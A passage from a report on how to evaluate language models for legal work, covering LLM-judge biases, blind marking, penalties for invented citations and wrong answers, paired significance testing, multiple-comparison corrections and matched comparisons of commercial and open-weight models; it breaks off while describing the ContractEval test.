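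A judge can also be reliable on one criterion and weak on another. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a test on writing appeal judgments, four legal experts checked an LLM judge's marks on 50 cases. The correlation was 0.77 for whether the verdict was consistent with the real one but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts. *GreekBarBench* (2025) makes such weaknesses easier to find, because two Greek lawyers gave separate marks for facts, cited articles and analysis. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o and an official committee marked models' attempts at a Polish legal exam. Their marks for style were similar, but GPT-4o was far more generous on substance and overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee found, even though it had been given the correct analysis. GPT-4o is now an old model and newer judges may do better, but it would still be risky to assume that a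 judge can mark legal substance because it marks style well.

### The Bengali study's two winners

The researchers collected 250 real questions from a Bangladeshi legal-help group on Facebook, but the published scores cover only 50 of them. All four models received the same prompt, which asked for a Bengali answer of no more than five sentences. The markers didn't know which model had written each answer.

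| Model | Lawyer's score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.25 | 3.61 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.96 | 3.77 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.38 | 3.18 | 0.20 |

The judge is a Google model and ranked a Google model first, but the last column makes favouritism less likely. If the judge had favoured Gemini, the gap between the two markers should be clearly smaller for Gemini than for the other models, but it is almost the same for Llama. The exception is GPT-4.1 mini, which the lawyer scored far higher than the judge did, especially for completeness (4.33 against 2.94). On clarity, the lawyer preferred GPT-4.1 mini to Gemini by 0.40 points, while the judge preferred Gemini by 0.15. A Bangladeshi lawyer may be better placed to assess what Bangladeshi readers will understand.

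The judge's preference for Gemini could easily be chance. In a test across all four models, the lawyer's preference for GPT-4.1 mini could also be chance, but a question-by-question comparison of the top two makes that unlikely (p = 0.001). Both markers ranked the two commercial models above the two open-weight ones, so the choice of marker affected only which model came first.

The study describes a panel of three lawyers who practised together on 20 answers, but it reports a single set of lawyer's scores and no figure for how well the three agreed. The plan also included rating whether each answer was safe to follow, but the published scores cover conciseness instead. Safety matters more than conciseness for members of the public who will act on the advice.

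### What blinding can and can't hide

Blind marking, which hides who or what wrote an answer, matters for LLM judges as well as human ones. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels naming the author can bias an LLM judge in either direction.

The text of an answer can identify the model even after its name is removed. A marker who has read two answers from Gemini 2.0 that begin with "Righto" will recognise the third. Headings, bullet points, length and the choice of sources give similar clues, and a link may contain the name of the product that supplied it. The Bengali researchers warn that format may have influenced their markers even though the answers were anonymous.

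The Thai bar study hid the source of the answers more thoroughly than most. Its examiners marked exam papers from eight models and 42 law students without knowing that any came from machines, so they had no reason to look for signs of machine writing. This kind of blinding works best when people and models write in the same format, and it is harder to arrange for chatbot answers full of links.

A tester can convert every answer to plain text, move the citations to a list in one standard style and shuffle the order separately for each marker. If layout matters to the buyer, a second group can mark the original versions for presentation only. At the end, the tester can also ask the markers which model they think wrote each answer. If they guess right much more often than chance, the marking wasn't really blind.

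### Longer answers

Both people and LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, measured this preference at 17.3% in LLM judges and 12.9% in humans. Since people showed most of the same preference, replacing the LLM judge with a lawyer may not solve the problem.

A longer legal answer may deserve its higher mark, though. In the German exam test, length and score correlated at 0.71 across the models. The official solutions cite 52 provisions on average and the models cited about 14.5, so most essays left out a great deal, and a model that wrote more had a better chance of covering the missing issues. As in the Romanian test, the correlation alone can't show whether models earned higher marks for covering more issues or just for writing more.

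To test whether markers reward length, the tester takes 20 answers and makes two new versions of each, one padded with repetition and one shortened without losing a legal point. Markers then score all three versions, with no marker seeing more than one version of the same answer. If the padded versions score higher than the originals, the markers are rewarding length. A rubric that lists the required points helps prevent this, because a repeated point earns its mark only once. If the client wants a short email, the prompt should set a word limit and the rubric should penalise going over it.

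### Order and family resemblance

An LLM judge that compares two answers side by side may favour one because of where it appears. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), which compared answers to 194 general prompts and saw each pair in both orders. The judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order changed. A judge choosing at random would do so half the time, so a higher rate means the judge is following the order. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma and 42.1% for Qwen. These are older models, and newer judges may be less affected by order. *MTalk-Bench* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the first answer by only 4.74%. Marking each answer separately, as both the Zurich and German tests did, avoids the problem.

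LLM judges can also favour answers from their own model or from related ones. Awuni and colleagues found that a judge from the same family gave an answer 6.7 percentage points more support on average than judges from other families did. The figure ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The simplest test for this bias checks whether, for example, a Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers to other models', but this can mislead because Qwen's answers may be better. That method made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased. When the researchers instead compared how different judges scored the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi showed the same bias, 7.6 points each.

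Judge models seem to prefer text from their own family partly because it is familiar. Such text was about twice as predictable to them, word for word, as text from other families, and accounting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. Hiding the model's name therefore won't remove the bias, because the judge can still respond to the wording.

Length doesn't explain this bias either. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers after the researchers controlled for length, while Llama models marked their own down on one criterion. Because the bias varies by model, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

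### Judges from several developers

A common remedy is to use judges from different developers and take the median (middle) score. Zubaer and colleagues did this with three open-weight judges, all of them also among the 32 models tested. The table shows the judges' scores, out of 100, for three of the models.

| Judge | GPT-oss-120b (open-weight) | Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (commercial) |
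|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 36.3 | 30.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30.7 | 36.9 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.5 | 23.6 | 26.6 |
| Median, taken case by case and averaged | 29.8 | 30.6 | 34.8 |

If GPT-oss had been the only judge, it would have tied with Claude Haiku. Both other judges scored it clearly lower than Claude Haiku, and its median score was clearly lower too. Using the median also limits the effect of one unusually strict judge, such as DeepSeek here.

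Taking the median of three judges' marks doesn't remove favouritism completely. Suppose two judges give an answer 60 and 70, and the third, which wrote the answer, gives it 68 when a fair mark would be 62. The median rises from 62 to 68. Zubaer and colleagues estimated the remaining advantage by comparing each judge's marks with the other two judges' marks on the same essays. Removing this advantage lowered the scores of the three models that served as judges by 1.6 to 2.7 points. The order of the models didn't change, but DeepSeek V4 Flash's lead over Qwen3.5-397B shrank from 2.3 points to 0.2.

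Taking the lowest score, as Fan and colleagues did, corrects for judges that are too generous, but the harshest judge's score then stands even when it is wrong. Their judges also disagreed about first place. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro above OpenAI's own GPT-5, by 82.2 to 78.1, while DeepSeek and Qwen ranked GPT-5 first. A judge therefore doesn't always favor a model from its own developer.

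Agreement between judges is good evidence that they are right only if their mistakes are independent. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges from leading developers ranked models on magistrate-level legal tasks in almost the same order, with an agreement score of 0.984, where 1 is complete agreement. One judge's bias is therefore unlikely to have decided the ranking, but all four could still be biased towards long or confident answers. The Thai judges shared an interpretation of the rules that one of the three examiners rejected.

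The safest panel contains no model from the families being ranked. If that isn't possible, the tester should publish each judge's scores as well as the median. Lawyers should also mark a random sample of the answers, plus those on which the judges disagree most. The random sample is necessary because the judges may all make the same mistake.

### How weights decide the winner

Most legal rubrics combine several marks into one score. Suppose model A scores 80 for accuracy, 60 for citations and 90 for form, while model B scores 76, 72 and 80.

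| Weights for accuracy, citations and form | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 73.0 | 74.8 | B |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 79.0 | 76.0 | A |

Vals AI used the first set of weights in its report on legal research products. If form stays at 10%, B wins when citations count for more than about 29%. Either set can be right, because a firm that wants a starting point for its own research may care most about citations, while someone sorting contracts may hardly need them.

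Weights can also be a by-product of how a test was built. *PLawBench* (2026) weights public consultations, case analysis and document drafting 2:5:3 because that is the ratio of questions in the test, which may not match the work of any particular firm. In the Bengali study, the LLM judge's overall scores are close to simple averages of the four criteria, but the lawyer's are up to 0.22 points below the averages, and the study doesn't explain why. The order of the models is the same either way. As with the mix of tasks, testers should fix the weights in advance and publish the separate marks.

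An average also lets good writing make up for legal errors. Some tests prevent this by requiring an answer to meet every criterion, or by capping the mark of any answer that reaches the wrong verdict.

### Invented citations

An invented citation may make an answer look better to a marker who doesn't check it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a "concreteness" bias, in which judges prefer answers with specific details such as numbers and technical terms, and a false section number is one such detail. The Zurich experts often found plausible references to laws and judgments that don't exist, and *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) reports confident invented citations from small models answering questions on Bangladeshi law. The tester should therefore look up every citation in a legal database before marking starts and give the results to the markers.

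The penalty for invented citations affects which model wins. Allens takes away the whole citation mark for one invented citation, which favours a model that cites two safe authorities over one that cites ten and invents one. An overlap score like the one in the German test has the opposite effect. It divides the number of provisions that appear in both the essay and the solution by the number that appear in either. Suppose the solution cites 50 provisions and a model cites 20, of which 10 match. Its score is 10 out of 60, or 16.7%. If the model adds five invented citations, the score falls only to 15.4%, but if it adds five that match, the score rises to 25%. Guessing can therefore raise the score even when most guesses are wrong. The score also treats an invented provision and a real but unnecessary one alike, though the invented one is far more serious in a court filing. It is better to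 report the number of invented citations separately than to include it only in an average.

### Refusals and admissions of ignorance

A model may decline to give legal advice, or it may respond that it can't find the law. A tester should count these two kinds of non-answer separately. A refusal may come from a chatbot's hidden instructions and disappear when the same model runs through an API. A response that the law can't be found can be the best possible answer, for example when the question asks for a judgment that doesn't exist. Fan and colleagues instructed models not to add disclaimers, but to point out when a question referred to a case that the prompt didn't include.

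Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. The cautious model gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and responds "I don't know" to the other 35. The confident model answers all 100 and gets 68 right and 32 wrong.

| Rule | Cautious model | Confident model | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark for each correct answer | 60 | 68 | Confident |
| Also subtract a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer | 58.75 | 60 | Confident |
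| Subtract a full mark instead | 55 | 36 | Cautious |
| Percentage correct among questions answered | 92.3% | 68% | Cautious |

If wrong answers lose no marks, a model can improve its score by guessing whenever it is unsure. If only the questions it answers are counted, it could score 100% by answering one easy question. Suppose instead that a right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses *p* marks and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 20% for a quarter-mark penalty, 50% for a full mark and 75% for three marks. A firm can set the penalty by deciding how sure it would want a junior lawyer to be before giving an answer without a warning. The prompt should state the penalty, and the test should include some questions with no answer.

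### Technical failures

If a request fails because the host's servers are down, the tester should send it again, and leave the question out for every model if the request keeps failing. An empty answer or one that stops halfway may be caused by the model itself, for example if it used up its output limit on reasoning. A user would get nothing from such an answer, so it should score zero in a test of products as sold. Leaving these answers out can raise a weak model's score, especially if the model fails mostly on the hard questions.

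In the German test, only 21 of 2,592 essays were empty, cut off or affected by an error, but 12 of them came from Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model that averaged 5.4 out of 100. If those 12 counted as zeros, leaving them out would raise its average to 6.4, still below the next model's 7.5. If the two models' scores had been closer, leaving those essays out could have changed the ranking.

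## How large must a difference be before one model can be called better?

The size of the difference needed depends mostly on how many questions the models answered and how often one model was right where the other was wrong. On a legal test of 200 questions, a lead of four percentage points can easily be due to chance.

Chance affects the scores in two ways. A tester asks only some of the questions a lawyer might ask, and those may happen to suit one model. A model may also answer the same question differently if asked again.

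The choice of questions matters because legal questions vary widely in difficulty. In the American research test by Drozdov and colleagues, the average pass rate was 44.2% on health law and 14.9% on family law. Models passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, and 29.9% of the others. A different sample from the same pool could therefore give quite different scores. When two models answer the same questions, a hard sample lowers both scores, so part of this effect cancels out in the difference between them. But the sample may still, by chance, include more of the questions that one model handles well.

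### The same legal question, twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured how much answers vary by asking three commercial models each of 500 hard questions 20 times. The questions came from US federal appeals in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names to make the models less likely to recall the real decision. The models then had to choose which party should win.

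The researchers set the temperature to 0 and chose the other settings to minimize randomness. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers didn't all name the same winner.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) |
| o1 | 14 of 50 (28%) |

The figure for o1 isn't directly comparable, because OpenAI fixes that model's temperature at 1 and the researchers tested it on only 50 of the questions.

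Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that answers can change even at temperature 0 because the companies' machines may do the arithmetic in a different order each time, which changes the rounding and occasionally a word. They couldn't check this on commercial models. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed only because they gave the arguments different weight.

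The three models were unstable on mostly different questions. Only 24 questions made all three unstable, though that is about twice the 11.5 expected if each model's instability were independent of the others'. A tester therefore can't remove the instability by dropping a few ambiguous questions.

These were deliberately hard cases, and the models are now old. A later study ran each task 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and its author summarises the results in *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025). On complex tasks, consistency was 97–100% for multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge, 17–61% for applying law to facts and under 26% for research. An answer counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, so these figures are lower than they would be under Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's definition. The article's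 title mentions 12,000 tests, which at 1,000 runs each would cover only a dozen pairings of model and task. The percentages may therefore be precise for a handful of tasks but of little use for predicting results on others.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reused the method for split decisions on 20 newer model set-ups, both commercial and open-weight. It isn't a direct replication, because it varied the arguments instead of repeating the same prompt. Four commercial models wrote the arguments for each side. The most persuasive of the four beat the least persuasive in 63% to over 90% of their contests, depending on which model decided the case. A test that repeats one fixed prompt doesn't show how much decisions vary with the arguments.

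Open-weight models also give different answers when asked the same question again. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked general and medical multiple-choice questions ten times each. Small models typically answered 50–80% of them consistently, and medium-sized models were much more consistent. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a similar problem on a longer task. A model extracted the legal issues from 50 judgments twice, with identical settings, and found the same issues both times in only 30 of them. The two runs agreed with each other about as closely as the model agreed with a human expert.

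A model's answers can change between runs without moving its average score much, because a change from right to wrong on one question can offset the opposite change on another. In *LAMUS* (2026), ten runs of Llama 3 8B on classifying legal arguments scored between 73.72% and 75.58%. That 1.86-point range is narrow, but it could still reverse the ranking of two models whose scores are one point apart.

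Marking can vary as well. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used LLM judges to recheck 15 claims that one model beats another. A Gemini judge agreed every time that Claude Opus 4.5 beats Opus 4.1 on a general test, while Claude Haiku agreed half the time and two Claude Sonnet models agreed 40% of the time.

### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose models A and B answer the same 200 legal questions, with these invented results:

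| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 140 | 20 |
| A wrong | 12 | 28 |

Model A answers 80% of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 76%. Both are right or both are wrong on 168 of the questions, so the comparison depends on the other 32, of which A got 20 right and B got 12. A fair coin tossed 32 times would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time.

A paired comparison turns these results into a margin of error. For each question, the tester subtracts B's score from A's to get a difference, *d*. Here *d* is 1 on 20 questions, −1 on 12 and 0 on 168, and its average is 0.04, or four percentage points. The standard error estimates how much that average would typically vary from one set of similar questions to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide written at Anthropic, gives a formula equivalent to this one, where *n* is the number of questions:

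**standard error = √[ sum of (*d* − average *d*)² ÷ (*n* × (*n* − 1)) ]**

The squared deviations add up to 31.68, so the standard error is √(31.68 ÷ 39,800) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the four-point lead, from about −1.5 to 9.5. The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't settle which model is better. A firm that has to choose today should still pick A if prices are equal, but it shouldn't pay much extra for it.

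Each *d* includes any randomness in the two answers, so this interval accounts for both the choice of questions and the variation between attempts. It doesn't account for a biased marker or a wrong answer key.

A common mistake is to treat the two scores as if they came from separate tests. A's standard error is 2.8 points and B's is 3.0, so the standard error of the difference would be √(2.8² + 3.0²) = 4.1 points, and the interval would run from about −4 to 12. The paired interval is narrower because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Here, pairing improves precision as much as doubling the number of questions would. But outsiders can do a paired comparison only if the testers publish each model's result on every question, and many publish only averages.

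### How many questions are enough?

A tester can estimate the number of questions in advance:

***n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of *d* ÷ (gap to detect)²**

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. In the example, the variance of *d* is 0.159 and the gap is 0.04, so the test needs about 780 questions. With 380 questions, it would detect a real four-point gap only about half the time. Detecting a two-point gap would take roughly four times as many questions as a four-point gap.

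In Miller's example, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and Miller recommends at least 1,000 for new tests. Many legal tests with fixed answers are far larger, but tests of open-ended legal work tend to be smaller. Harvey's private set of agent tasks has 120 questions. If models disagreed on them in the same pattern as in Miller's example, the gap would have to be about ten points for an 80% chance of detecting it. Vals AI's 2025 legal research report used 199 questions, and the AI products scored within four points of each other, which is too narrow a range to rank them with confidence from the averages alone.

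The variance of *d* isn't known before the test, but a pilot can estimate it. The tester runs both models on, say, 50 questions and counts how often only one model is right. If that happens on 8% of the questions instead of 16%, the full test needs about half as many questions. Partial credit can also reduce the number needed, because scores vary less than when every answer gets full marks or nothing.

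### Several questions from one case

The formula assumes the questions are independent. Many legal tests ask several questions about the same dispute, and a model that misreads the facts may get them all wrong. Such questions form a cluster, which provides less evidence than the same number of questions about separate disputes.

If the 200 questions came from 40 disputes, five from each, and the difference between A and B were always the same within a dispute, the test would be only as informative as one with 40 independent questions. Usually the differences within a dispute are only partly correlated. If each dispute supplies *m* questions and the correlation is *r*, the variance of the average difference grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With five questions per dispute and an *r* of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 200 questions are then as informative as about 67 independent ones,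 and the standard error rises from 2.8 points to 4.9.

Miller measured the effect of clustering in general tests of real models. Allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test, which has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and raised it by only 10% on another. Because the effect varies so much, the tester has to calculate it from the results, and Miller gives a version of the paired formula that does this.

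Hemrajani's five tasks all concerned the insect in the drink, so they formed a single cluster. Suttle and Lillis had each of their model set-ups make about 1,200 decisions, but on only 15 cases, and they treated every decision as independent in their significance tests. Their results are strong evidence about how the models decide those 15 cases, but weaker evidence about hard cases in general.

The simplest solution is to ask one question per case. If that discards too many questions, the tester can average the differences within each case and then apply the paired formula to those averages.

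### Why repeats can't replace new questions

Asking every question several times and averaging the scores reduces the variation between attempts, but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Miller gives the example of a test with 198 questions. With one answer per question, the smallest gap that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, or 1,980 in total, it falls to 7.5. On the same assumptions, an unlimited number of repeats would only reduce it to about 6.6, while using 1,980 different questions with one answer each would reduce it to about 4.2.

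Repeating questions is still useful, because a good legal question can cost far more to write than to run again. The first few repeats help most. In another of Miller's examples, a second answer to each question removes a third of the variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds. Allens ran each question three times, which made its scores steadier, but the test still had only 30 questions.

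Repeats become misleading when testers count them as new questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also found that GPT-4o chose the party that won in court 53.9% of the time, Claude 52.9% and Gemini 46.4%, each with a margin of error of about one point. They concluded that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance and Gemini worse. But a one-point margin assumes 10,000 independent answers, and these were 20 answers to each of 500 questions. Allowing for that widens the margin to about four points, so none of the three models is clearly different from chance. This doesn't affect the finding that the models contradicted themselves.

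Some testers lower the temperature to make repeated answers agree. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that low temperature. For example, a model might answer one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature 0, it might always get the first right and the second wrong. Its answers would then vary less between repeats, but its score would depend more on which of the two questions is in the test, and more repeats wouldn't reduce that dependence.

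A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on 30 points, three from each of ten contracts, with three runs each. In one of the results it reports, the answers stayed the same across all three runs on 24 points, of which 21 were right and three were wrong. In another, they stayed the same on 25 points, of which 21 were right and four were wrong.

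Repeated runs also help when testing whether a change of settings matters. In the same study, changing the amount or order of the output the testers requested altered four of the 90 labels from a system called Jev. Running Jev again with no change also altered four. Without that repeat run, a reader might have attributed the first four changes to the format of the request.

### How ranking many models produces false winners

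A 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable for one planned comparison. But 30 models make 435 pairs, and at that rate about 22 pairs would show a "significant" difference even if all 30 models were equally good.

First place is especially prone to this, because a model comes first partly through luck. If those 30 equal models disagreed about as often as A and B did on the 200 questions, the luckiest would typically score about four points above the average and the unluckiest about four below. An ordinary paired test of first against last would then show an eight-point gap with a standard error of 2.8, which looks conclusive even though the models are equal. Readers should therefore give little weight to a model's exact position on a leaderboard like LegalBench's, which has 149 models and only small gaps near the top.

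Holm's correction sets a stricter standard when there are more comparisons. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equal. For 153 pairs, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 153, or about 0.0003, the next below 0.05 ÷ 152, and so on until one fails. That pair and all the pairs after it count as undecided. The chance of even one false winner in the whole table is then at most about 5%.

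The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. A firm that only wants to know whether a new model beats its current one can avoid it by naming that comparison before the test and making no others. A firm that has already ranked 30 models can retest the top two on new questions.

### What LexRubric found about close rankings

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to 18 models on Chinese law. Its test has 649 open-ended tasks. Of these, 473 are based mostly on real requests for legal help, such as one from a user whose friend had repeatedly transferred money to them and later sued to get it back as a loan. The other 176 are written in the style of judicial exams.

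Legal experts wrote 12,337 marking criteria, an average of 19 per task. Each criterion adds or deducts up to ten points, and an LLM judge, Qwen3.6-27B, decides whether the answer meets it. The score is the percentage of available points earned. Four of the models were general commercial models, nine were general open-weight models and five were legal models.

To compare two models, the researchers used a paired bootstrap. Software draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both models' scores on each task together, calculates the gap between the models and repeats the process 20,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval.

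The interval for the difference in score excluded zero for 143 of the 153 model pairs, and 141 pairs still differed after Holm's correction. Most of the ranking is therefore robust to the choice of tasks. But the top three models, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3-Max, were statistically indistinguishable. Kimi, which is open-weight, led the commercial Qwen3.6-Max-Preview by only 0.09 points (75.21% to 75.12%), with an interval from −1.06 to 1.25.

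This interval implies a standard error of about 0.6 points, far below the 2.8 in the 200-question example. LexRubric has more tasks and gives partial credit across many criteria. Even so, if Kimi's true lead were 0.09 points, a test would need more than 200,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The choice of judge adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. Chen and colleagues marked the answers again with three other judges:

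| Judge | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Kimi's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (main judge) | 75.21% | 75.12% | 0.09 |
| GLM-5.1 | 73.17% | 73.57% | −0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 72.29% | 71.85% | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.84% | 66.40% | 1.44 |

The order reversed when GLM-5.1 was the judge. Kimi's lead was largest when Kimi itself was the judge, and that lead lies outside the interval calculated with the main judge. The order was more consistent across judges when the gap between models was larger. Each of the other judges agreed with the main judge on the order of at least 98.7% of the 153 pairs. Three legal experts, who marked six of the models on 50 tasks, agreed with the main judge on the order of 90% of pairs on average.

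How Chen and colleagues selected the tasks may also have widened the gaps. They tried the tasks on a large, a medium and a small Qwen3 model, revised those that didn't separate the three properly, and removed any that still didn't. This makes the test better at detecting differences, but the gaps may be smaller on the questions a law firm gets.

### Reporting ties instead of exact ranks

A table that lists Kimi first and Qwen second suggests a difference that the test didn't find. It is better to report groups of models that the test can't separate. The groups can overlap, as in this invented example, where every pair needs a gap of at least four points to count as different:

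| Model | Score | Group | Possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | X | 1–2 |
| B | 78% | X and Y | 1–3 |
| C | 75% | Y | 2–3 |
| D | 66% | Z | 4 |

Model A can be better than model C even though model B is tied with both. Putting all three in one group would hide the difference between A and C, but separating B from either model would imply a difference that the test didn't find. Groups can instead be marked with letters, so that two models are tied if they share a letter. B then shares one letter with A and another with C. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that clearly beat it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number it clearly beats. In a real test, the gap needed to call one model better differs from pair to pair, so the tester should work out the groups from the corrected paired comparisons.

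A tie doesn't prove that two models are equally good, since most models will tie on a small enough test. To call models equal for practical purposes, the tester has to decide beforehand how small a gap wouldn't matter, and then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. If a firm doesn't care about gaps under two points, it can treat LexRubric's top two as equal under the main judge and choose by price or confidentiality. The same firm couldn't treat A and B from the 200-question test as equal, because A could be more than nine points better.

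## Do commercial models still beat open-weight ones when conditions are matched?

The best commercial models still lead on most legal tests, often by a modest margin, but an open-weight model can beat a commercial one at the same price. Very large gaps usually come from comparing a leading commercial model with an open-weight one small enough to run on a single graphics card.

### How the choice of pair changes the answer

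*NitiBench+* gave every model the same Thai questions, prompt and search tool. Even so, its scores give four different answers, depending on which two models the reader compares:

| Basis for choosing the pair | Commercial model | Open-weight model | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of each group | Claude Fable 5.1: 7.78 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 6.39 | Commercial, by 1.39 |
| Same price, about $0.024 per question | Claude Haiku 5.5: 4.62 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 6.39 | Open-weight, by 1.77 |
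| Best commercial model against one that fits on a 48 GB graphics card | Claude Fable 5.1: 7.78 | Qwen3.8 27B: 5.48 | Commercial, by 2.30 |
| Best commercial model against one with 8 billion parameters | Claude Fable 5.1: 7.78 | Qwen3-8B: 0.96 | Commercial, by 6.82 |

The last row mostly reflects the models' size and age. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B are both open-weight, yet the gap between them is almost four times the gap between the best models of the two groups. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its output, so a gap between the groups reflects the size, training and age of the models that companies choose to publish.

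Matching models by size would help, but commercial developers rarely disclose the size of their models. Vaddi approximated a match by testing open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters against two cheap commercial ones, and an open-weight model ranked first with the direct prompt. *SteuerLLM* (2026) comes closer to isolating one disadvantage of openness. Its developers trained two versions of a model for German tax law, leaving the private training data out of one so that they could release it fully. The open version earned 23% of the available marks and the other earned 28%. They scored the same on corporate tax, which carried the most marks.

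Comparing models released at the same time gives commercial models an advantage of a few months' progress. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each open-weight model with the first public commercial model to reach the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, so a tester who compared Kimi with a commercial model about two months older would expect a tie. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

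The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Part of the difference may arise because developers can tune a model on public questions. This is another reason to keep the legal test questions unpublished.

A lag in general ability doesn't convert neatly into a legal score either. Thirteen of the models on *NitiBench+* also have a score on a general index. The two rankings agreed broadly, with a correlation of 0.67, but among the index's top eight the correlation was only 0.19. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was ninth on the index and fifth on Thai law. (The index ran the Claude models with extended thinking and the Thai test didn't, so some of the movement comes from settings.)

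Nobody outside Anthropic or its partners can run Claude on their own machines, so a strict match on hardware is impossible. A firm can only measure how much quality it gives up by using a model that fits the machines it has. The leading open-weight models often don't fit. Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 GB even at 4 bits each. Storing the weights alone would take twelve 48 GB cards.

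### Why firms accept a weaker model

Confidentiality is the main reason to use an open-weight model. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that lawyers' duties to their clients make firms wary of sending documents to outside servers. *XLaw-JP-27B* was built for Japanese firms, courts and public bodies that can't send them at all. Government inspectorates have the same problem, according to *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026). Renting an open-weight model from a host gives up much of this advantage, because the documents still go to an outside server.

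Cost is a weaker reason to choose local models. Liu and colleagues describe them as cheaper because they have no per-token fee, but estimate that running GPT-4.1 on their test of 102 contracts would cost about $50, or 49 cents per contract. A local model still needs a machine and someone to maintain it.

A firm that has checked an open-weight model on its own contracts can also keep using exactly that version, whereas a commercial developer may change or retire a model. Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone is generally not a good enough reason to choose a closed model over an open-weight one. That makes sense for scientists, who need others to be able to repeat their work, but a firm can accept more risk because it can rerun the same 50 questions every month and see whether the answers have changed. A fixed version also has a drawback, because its training data doesn't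 include statutes passed later and the firm has to supply them.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. A tester may therefore find it as hard to rule out contamination for Qwen as for Claude.

### What ContractEval measured

Liu and colleagues tested whether open-weight models could match commercial ones at finding risky clauses in contracts. They used the test portion of CUAD, a public collection of real commercial contracts in which trained law students, supervised by lawyers, had marked 41 types of clause. Each of the 4,128 test items pairs a contract with a question, such as whether one party's liability is uncapped. In about 70% of the items, the contract doesn't contain the relevant clause.

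Each model received the full contract, one question, and instructions to copy out the relevant sentences exactly or answer "No related clause." An answer counted as a hit only if it contained the whole passage the annotators had marked.

The main measure, F1, combines precision and recall. Recall is the share of marked passages that the model captured in full (hits). Precision is hits divided by hits plus false alarms, where a false alarm is a clause the model offered when the contract has none.

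**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

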